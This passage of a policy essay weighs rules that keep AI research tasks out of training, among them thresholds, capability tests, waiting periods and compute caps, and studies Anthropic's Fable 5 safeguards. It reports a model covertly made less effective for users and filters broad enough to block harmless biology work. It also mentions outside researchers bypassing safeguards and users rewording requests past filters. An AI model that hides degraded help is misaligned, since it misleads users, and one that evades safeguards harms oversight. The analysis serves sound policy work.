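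A compute threshold also has to count all the training behind a model, whoever did it. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on each machine learning contest in at most three days with eight graphics processors. Even if each processor ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second without a break, that comes to about 2 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 50,000 times less than 10²⁶. If the threshold counted each run separately, a developer could add machine learning practice to a finished model without reaching the threshold. Another developer could do the same to a model with published weights if the rule covered only the model's original developer.

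OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins. Kaplan replied that RL can greatly improve a model without changing this loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3.

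A loss limit therefore doesn't cover the training stage that a task exclusion mainly concerns. It might even increase the need for an exclusion, since Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on RL.

### Capability tests and if-then rules

IFP proposes a conditional form of "pacing", which means deliberately controlling the speed of AI progress. The government would specify which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that activity into safety research, protection against AI-related harm, or wider use of existing AI. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about the danger reach a compromise, because someone who expects no danger should also expect the restrictions never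 to apply.

IFP also sets five criteria for policies in this area. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and have benefits even if automated AI R&D turns out to be harmless. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

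A permanent training exclusion leaves existing models alone, so it would do little to limit the spread of existing AI. But if the danger never appeared, developers would have given up the benefits of training on these tasks for nothing. The exclusion would also put cautious companies at a disadvantage if their rivals relabeled tasks to get around it. An if-then exclusion, which would begin only when a model passed a threshold, would avoid much of the unnecessary loss. But the threshold would have to be low, because an exclusion that began after a model had become a good AI researcher would be too late. Moonshot was late in this way when it removed its security material after Kimi K3 had already learned to carry out cyberattacks.

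Anthropic's chief executive also favours capability thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under pacing, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block models that passed them if safety had not improved to match. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

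Choosing values requires a good test, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Small sample sizes are part of the problem. Suppose a law applies to models that complete at least half of a set of research tasks, and a model's true success rate is 60%. On a test of 20 tasks, the model has about a 13% chance of scoring below half and falling outside the law. With 100 tasks, the chance is under 2%. But long research projects are expensive to write and run, so tests of them tend to be small. For example, RE-Bench has seven environments and TasteVal has eight problems.

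Companies may also treat the tests as a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company couldn't game. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, and that judging models case by case could let companies proceed dangerously with official approval.

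These are good reasons not to rely on a pass mark alone, but a capability test still has an advantage over any task rule, because if the tester gives the model notes and tools, the score reflects everything that contributes to its AI research ability. The rule-maker can also reuse the definition of excluded tasks to write the test, where mistakes in the definition do less harm. If somebody wrongly includes a hurricane contest, the test takes a little longer, but no agent loses any practice. Excluding these tasks also helps the test, because a developer that has kept them out of training can't have trained the model to pass it.

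### Waiting periods and limits on research compute

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. During that time, the new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", in the wording quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Unlike a block on customers, the wait would apply to the company's own staff.

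A simple calculation shows when a wait matters. If researchers keep using the old model in the meantime, and the next model takes longer than the wait to build, then

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

W is the length of the wait, and s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays the next model by about five days. The delay is 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research and 54 days if it makes research ten times faster. The rule therefore causes little delay while the feedback loop is weak, and more as the loop gets stronger.

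Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, used a more detailed model and found a modest effect. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid that version by making a series of updates that are each too small to be significant. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

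Anthropic has begun a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company compares it to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what as exempt safety work. A law would have the same problem unless it defined the difference. Training an interpretability probe could count as either, depending on what the researchers do with the results. It's also unclear whether speeding up a data loader "enhances the capabilities" of the next model or only makes it cheaper to train.

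These borderline tasks also cause trouble for an exclusion, but mistakes about them do less harm here. If a regulator wrongly treats the probe as capability work, safety researchers have to use the older model for up to 90 days. Under an exclusion, the agent would never practice the task. Hospitals and climate scientists would lose nothing directly, because they could use the new model as soon as it was released.

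A company could instead limit the share of its computing that it uses to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20% and customers get about half of the total. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capability work or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then check them. Such a limit would slow research by people as well as by agents, so it would still work even if an agent's skill came entirely from permitted tasks. It would also slow the development of models that are better at medicine or data science.

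Dean and Larsen count computing with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as the work classified as harmless can't make models much more capable.

To support this, the company would describe about 30 of its supposedly harmless projects in each report, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 10% of that computing went to capability work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

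The logs could also help enforce a task exclusion. For each research job, the company would record the code, datasets and computing time used. An auditor could check these records for training environments missing from the developer's list.

### Broad prohibitions

Some proposals would ban whole areas of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and leave smaller runs alone. The ban would cover successors to some models already public, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

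The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous. It would cover research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability", and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblower reports. This wording could cover much of machine learning, although Scher and colleagues say they target the restriction narrowly. For example, a more efficient way to train a medical chatbot might also be a step towards superintelligence.

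A meteorologist could still train a small hurricane network without approval, and everyone could keep using existing AI. But no company could train a much larger general agent, so every field would lose the improvements such an agent might have brought. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse, because they consider the alternative worse. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

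In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could get up to 20 years in prison.

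Critics say this covers ordinary AI. The ban would criminalise today's AI, according to the title of a November article in the magazine Reason. The critics have some grounds, since the wording doesn't specify which humans or how broad a range. Current models already outperform most people at translation, programming and mathematics, though not the best experts in every field. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Any model that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions arguably modifies its functions.

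Roll Call reports that Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants a more measured approach. A court might read the definition narrowly, but companies can't count on that when the penalty is 20 years in prison. US courts generally expect criminal laws to be clearer than civil ones.

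Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to the purpose of a task exclusion. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, it would outlaw models that "recursively self-improve", or that independently alter their main goals or the systems for containing them and shutting them down. Companies could resume such work only once the government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved it. The agency would also license training and deployment, and independent auditors would work inside every leading company. These details come from a summary Khanna gave CNBC.

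The bill's effect would depend on what "recursively self-improve" means. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. If the bill covered the whole spectrum, it would ban much of what AI companies do now. If it covered only self-improvement without human involvement, a company could comply by having a person approve each step, even if agents did nearly all the work.

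### Which instruments can support a narrow rule

The table compares the instruments on the three criteria and lists what each would still need from a definition of AI research tasks.

| Instrument | Covers ability learned from permitted tasks? | Harmless work at risk | What an outsider checks | What it needs from a task definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for large runs | Only if the regulator also tests the model | Any large run that has to wait for approval | Applications and training records | Conditions on what the developer may train on |
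| Ban on the result | Yes, if tests detect it | Abilities that overlap with AI research | Test results | Tasks for the test |
| Compute threshold | Only by selecting models for other rules | None until another rule applies | Computing records | Nothing |
| If-then capability threshold | Yes, if tests detect it | Little until a model passes | Test results | Tasks for the test |
| Waiting period | Yes, for a limited time | Research that the company wrongly classes as capability work | Logs of how staff use the model | A line between capability and other work |
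| Cap on research compute | Yes, by slowing all capability research | Research on better models for any field | Logs of every job | The same line |
| Broad prohibition | Yes | Most new general models | Chips, staff interviews and reports | A definition of forbidden research |

Capability tests and waiting periods look like the best additions to a narrow rule. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, above a threshold of 10²⁵, and leaves the excluded tasks out of training. The model still learns AI research from ordinary coding and scores above the capability threshold. The developer must then wait before using it for AI research, but hospitals and other customers can use it immediately. If the test misses the ability, a wait that applies to every new frontier model still provides some protection. But a wait only delays the use of the skill. To stop it altogether, an agency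 would need the power to block the model.

A compute cap would protect better if the logs were reliable, but it would also hinder useful research more. A broad prohibition could replace the task rule entirely, but it makes sense only for someone who thinks the danger justifies giving up most new general models.

The definition of AI research can be broader for some measures than for others. Wrongly including a task adds a little work to a capability test, delays a project by weeks under a waiting period, and stops models from practicing the task at all under an exclusion. A regulator could therefore test models on anything that resembles AI research, apply the waiting period to a shorter list of tasks, and exclude from training only those it is most confident are AI research.

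## Starting broad or starting narrow, and revising the rule

Any list of excluded tasks will contain mistakes, so the rule-maker has to plan how to find and correct them. The rule can start broad and allow more tasks as evidence arrives, or start narrow and exclude more. Anthropic started broad in June 2026 with the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. One safeguard concerned AI development, but it restricted what customers could use the model for, not what the model practised in training. The case is therefore evidence about setting and revising a rule on AI research, but not about how an exclusion affects a model's abilities.

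### A hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for risky content. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user saw a notice. For AI development, Anthropic wrote in the original system card, a safety document, that it would instead "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM (large language model) development" and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The passage survives in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, the systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by altering the request, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting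 a small part of its weights.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But researchers had no way to know whether their requests were affected. The word "frontier" suggests the largest models at leading companies, yet a student speeding up a data loader for a small model may send much the same code as an engineer at one of those companies. Safety researchers couldn't tell either, since many of them train and modify language models.

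Anthropic's examples also don't fit neatly within any one of the three candidate rules. A data loader is part of a pretraining pipeline, so Anthropic's wording seems to cover it, but the narrow rule allows it. Even the broad rule would allow much of chip design, because an agent can lay out a circuit without fitting a model or using an accelerator.

Much of the criticism was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for biology. Others objected to the limit itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone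 else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that scientists working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. If Anthropic's estimate was right, the limit would have affected few such scientists, but nobody outside the company could check because the people affected didn't know they had been limited.

Anthropic wanted a limit because Fable 5 might speed up other developers with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit also holds back the developers most willing to break those terms, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

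Anthropic hid the limit so that the filter could be much narrower. People can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to block many requests beyond those it is meant to stop. Within 48 hours Anthropic called hiding the limit "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests. Mowshowitz thinks that even ten times as many interventions would do less damage if users could see them, because with a hidden limit everyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage.

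Developers can get around an exclusion rule, like a visible filter, by choosing their words carefully. Mowshowitz quotes a user, probably joking, who says he gets help with interpretability research as long as he keeps mentioning safety and never says "improve".

### How wide to make the safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking its safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who slightly tricks the classifier then usually gains access only to something in the margin, not to the dangerous abilities.

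An exclusion rule could also have a margin, for example by adding data loaders and neural-network kernels to what the narrow rule excludes. If a developer then got a relabelled task past the reviewers, it would more often be a borderline task than one at the core of AI research.

How broad the rule should be depends on how accurately reviewers can judge a task. Suppose they score each task from 0 to 100 for its relevance to AI research, and the rule aims to exclude every task with a true score of 70 or more. Their scores follow a bell curve around the true score, and the typical error in the table is the standard deviation of that curve.

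| Typical error | Reviewers exclude scores above | Chance of missing a task whose true score is 70 | Chance of excluding a task whose true score is 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 50% | 7% |
| 10 points | 60 | 16% | 31% |
| 10 points | 50 | 2% | 69% |
| 5 points | 60 | 2% | 16% |

With a typical error of 10 points, the reviewers have to exclude most of the harmless tasks at 55 to be nearly sure of catching the risky ones at 70. If they halve their error, they can catch just as many risky tasks while excluding only 16% of the harmless ones. A wide margin therefore makes the most sense early, when reviewers are still learning to tell tasks apart.

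Anthropic started with a broad biology filter for Fable 5 and later narrowed it. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions. Even "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new version, released on 7 August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

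Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. If the tests are comparable, 1,000 biology fallbacks under the launch filter would have fallen to 150 in August and 90 in November, and 1,000 cybersecurity fallbacks to 400 and then 160.

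These figures count all blocks, whether or not they were mistaken. Cybersecurity blocks fell partly because Anthropic changed the rule to let Fable 5.1 find software flaws but not write exploits for them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Fewer blocks could also mean that more harmful requests get through, although Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust.

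The safeguards also affected some users far more than others. At launch, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, by Anthropic's count, but the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The later changes helped people with everyday questions first. In August, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, and in November Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. An exclusion rule might be relaxed in a similar order, with taxi-fare contests allowed again early while people continued to argue about protein and hurricane networks, which are more useful and also closer to AI research.

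### A limit applied during training

In November, Anthropic went beyond restricting use. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising kernels for AI chips and improving language model architectures. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that related abilities such as agentic coding were unaffected.

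This is the closest a major developer is known to have come to excluding AI research from training, and the result is much stronger than Moonshot's. If Opus 5.5 counts as the starting point, residual ability on these skills was near zero, compared with 83% on Moonshot's exploit test. The result suggests that a developer can hold back particular research skills while the model improves at others, which the evidence on transfer gave little reason to expect.

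How far the account supports an exclusion depends on whether Anthropic left tasks out of training or trained the model to perform worse on them. If Anthropic suppressed a skill the model had already learned, the model could still have the knowledge, as many of the public models that had undergone unlearning did. Kernels and architectures are also only part of AI research, and the account includes no results for data science or scientific computing, where a broad rule would do most of its damage.

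A limit in the weights has a clear advantage over a filter because it also applies to customers with special access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so both have the limit. The limit would also answer Howard's objection if Anthropic's own researchers used the limited version, but the method doesn't prevent a company from keeping a stronger one for itself.

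### Mistakes that nobody reports

When Fable 5 blocks a user, the user sees a notice and can send feedback or appeal. Anthropic uses these reports to tune its classifiers, and it has a commercial reason to act on them. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Users aren't told when a model lacks a skill because a rule kept it from practising. If an agent splits a hospital's scans badly, the statistician there may not notice the mistake. If she does, she will probably blame the model, since she has no sign that a training rule caused it. She also can't compare the agent with one that practised the task, because the developer never trained one. So an exclusion is more like Anthropic's hidden limit than its visible one, even if the developer publishes the rule. The rule-maker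 therefore has to look for tasks that the rule should not have excluded.

Complaints would be a poor guide even if people made them, because they come mostly from those who lose access, and someone who gets help with a dangerous task has no reason to complain. Anthropic widened a Fable 5 filter in June after an outside test in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

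Anthropic says the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Even so, a single test led to a wider filter within weeks, while narrowing the biology filter took two months of work. Rule-makers need to plan tests for both excluding too much and excluding too little, or they will revise the rule in response to whichever mistake attracts attention.

### Which mistakes can be undone

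The best argument for starting broad is that a developer can correct a needless exclusion later. Further training can add a skill to a finished model, as it did for Du and colleagues, but nobody can recall published weights after finding that a permitted task taught the model too much.

Models that stay on a company's own servers are somewhere in between. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at once in June. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the work it has already done, and if the model has helped design a better successor, the successor remains.

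However, a broad start loses useful work for as long as it lasts. In the earlier worked comparison, the broad rule lost 14 units more than the narrow one. Suppose that is the loss per year. If the rule-maker starts broad and finishes a review in six months, the extra loss is 7 units, and the broad start is worthwhile if it prevents more than 7 units of lasting harm in that time. If the review takes three years, it has to prevent more than 42. Allowing the tasks back into training after three years doesn't recover the research that climate scientists and biologists would have done in the meantime.

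Anthropic had another reason to start with a broad filter, but it applies less well to training. Waiting for a precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so the broad filter gave most users a better model sooner. In training, the usual alternative to a broad exclusion is a narrower one rather than a delay. Anthropic's argument applies only if the regulator would otherwise stop the training run.

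A temporary exclusion may also last longer than planned. Anthropic had paying customers who wanted the filters narrowed and had assigned engineers to the work, but many professional biologists were still waiting after five months. Some can now get Mythos through a verification programme, but a training exclusion can't make exceptions for trusted users unless the developer trains a second model. A regulator would feel less pressure to narrow its rule than Anthropic did. People would blame the regulator if it returned a task to training and something went wrong, but few would notice a missing skill. The case for starting broad is much weaker if nobody has funded the review in advance.

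### Testing the rule on a smaller model

An ablation on a smaller model could provide most of the evidence for a review. Researchers would train four versions of the same model, one with no exclusion and one under each of the three candidate rules, all with the same amount of practice. They would compare the versions on AI research tasks and on tasks from the three most affected fields, which are data science, scientific computing and systems work. To see which excluded tasks matter, they could add them back one group at a time, such as medical imaging contests or work on GPU solvers.

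The field tests should include mistakes that users tend to miss, such as a split of patient scans that leaks test data into the training set, or a solver whose error shrinks too slowly. A systems task could use a kernel that gives wrong answers only for unusual input sizes. An outside group should keep the tests secret and repeat some of the training, because a developer that wants to train on the excluded tasks again would benefit from a result showing that those tasks add little to AI research ability.

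The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose the model without an exclusion solves 50% of data science tasks, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40%. The number of independent tasks each model needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks per model. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560.

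Researchers need fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones, because hard tasks then pull down both scores. What matters is d, the share of tasks that only one of the two models solves:

n = 7.85 × (d − 0.10²) / 0.10²

If 15% of the tasks are solved by the unrestricted model alone and 5% by the restricted model alone, then d, the share solved by exactly one model, is 20%, and the test needs about 150 tasks. If the two models' successes are independent, d is 50% and the test again needs 385 tasks.

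Few existing benchmarks are this large. With the 75 contests in MLE-bench and a d of 20%, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points or more. RE-Bench is far too small for this. Researchers could write several tasks around each dataset, but those tasks would not be independent. If they write five per dataset and results within a dataset have a correlation of 0.3, they need 2.2 times as many tasks, or about 850 instead of 385. Running the same task again makes its score more precise but doesn't replace a new task.

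Testing four areas also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one in four independent tests is about 19%. Bringing that overall chance back to 5% takes about 550 tasks per area without pairing. Scores also vary between identical training runs. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the gap between single runs of two versions has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points from chance alone. Averaging three runs of each version reduces this to about 2.4 points.

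Researchers should also be careful with a result that shows no difference. With 50 paired tasks and a d of 20%, equal scores would still be consistent with a real loss of 12 points. With 385 paired tasks, they would rule out a loss of more than about 4.5 points. Running the ablation on models of two sizes would also help show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

### Results that should change the rule

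The rule-maker should decide what each result would mean before seeing any results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's own risk assessments lack this step. He says the company gathers a lot of data and then judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and he asks what score on the biology tests would have counted as crossing it.

The table gives possible triggers. The thresholds are illustrative and match what a test with several hundred paired tasks could detect. A change counts as "less than 5 points" only if the whole 95% interval lies below 5.

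| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Excluding another group of tasks lowers the AI research score by at least 10 points and every field score by less than 5 | Widen the rule to cover that group |
| Returning a group raises a field score by at least 10 points and the AI research score by less than 5 | Narrow the rule by returning that group |
| Returning a group raises both scores by at least 10 points | Compare the harm with the forfeited value, using the cost formula |
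| The rule lowers the AI research score by less than 5 points, and so would any broader rule that auditors could enforce | End the rule |
| An agency gains the power to block dangerous models, and its tests prove reliable | End the rule, or keep only its core |
| A new model is far better at AI research than the ablation predicted | Review the rule at once |

Audits can also lead to a change in the rule. If they show that developers have replaced an excluded group of tasks with permitted ones that teach the same skill, the rule-maker should test and judge both groups together.

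Reviews have to keep pace with new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of 84 and 69 days. At that rate, an annual review could come after four or five new models. If a rule took effect on 1 January 2027, the first review could be due on 30 June 2027, with another every six months. Developers would submit the ablation results a month before each review.

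The rule should also specify what happens if a review is late. The core exclusions could continue until evidence supports removing them, because removing them by mistake would be harder to undo. The safety margin could expire on the review date unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons. But if the review is late because a developer hasn't submitted its results, the margin should stay in force for that developer so that it doesn't gain from the delay.
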